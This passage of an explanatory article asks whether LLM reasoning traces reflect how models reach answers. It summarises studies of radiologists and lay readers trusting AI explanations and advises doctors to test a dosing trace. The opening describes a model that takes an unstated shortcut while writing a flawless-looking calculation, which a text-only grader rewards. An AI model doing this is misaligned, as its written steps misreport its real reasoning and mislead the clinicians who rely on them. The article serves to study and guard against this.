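Neither kind of reward ensures that the steps produce the answer. The grader scores only the text, so a model that halves the dose because of the patient's age and then writes a flawless calculation would get full marks. Training for faithfulness in the strict sense requires an intervention. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that penalises a model if its answer stays the same when its reasoning changes, and another that trains a model to write steps that influence its answer. The second improved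 results on mathematical tests such as GSM8K, which is promising, but a model can take shortcuts much more easily in a diagnosis than in a calculation.

### What a reader can learn from the steps

A doctor who checks every line of the dosing trace against the patient's record, the drug's label and a calculator can accept the answer even if the model reached it by a shortcut. Faithfulness matters more when the doctor can't check everything, or wants to know how the model will handle other patients, for whom the shortcut may fail.

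The best evidence that written steps help professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

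Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in part. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who had the steps followed it 30% of the time, about the same as those who had just a diagnosis (25% to 31%). Both groups did much better than radiologists given a ranked list of five diagnoses, who followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In the cases where every form of advice was equally right or wrong, the steps made no significant difference.

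The opposite worry is that fluent reasoning persuades people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong:

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
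|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that traces make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but in this table traces raised acceptance only of right answers. The results for explanations written afterwards fit the conclusion slightly better. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points mean little. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time, which is a stronger reason for caution.

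Some errors are also much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people explanations of moral judgments, most of which contained a deliberate flaw. Readers reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to notice flaws. A doctor would presumably do better on a medical trace than these ordinary readers did, but experience doesn't fully protect people from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82% to 46% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category.

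A professional should therefore check a trace for omissions as well as mistakes. The dosing trace, for example, includes no check that the patient's creatinine is stable, which the Cockcroft–Gault formula assumes. Working out a rough answer before reading the model's would also help.

The doctor can also run a simple test by changing the creatinine in the question from 1.4 to 1.0 and asking again. The clearance should now be 70 mL/min, which calls for the full dose. If the model still halves the dose, the doctor has good reason to distrust the first trace, even if it looked sound.
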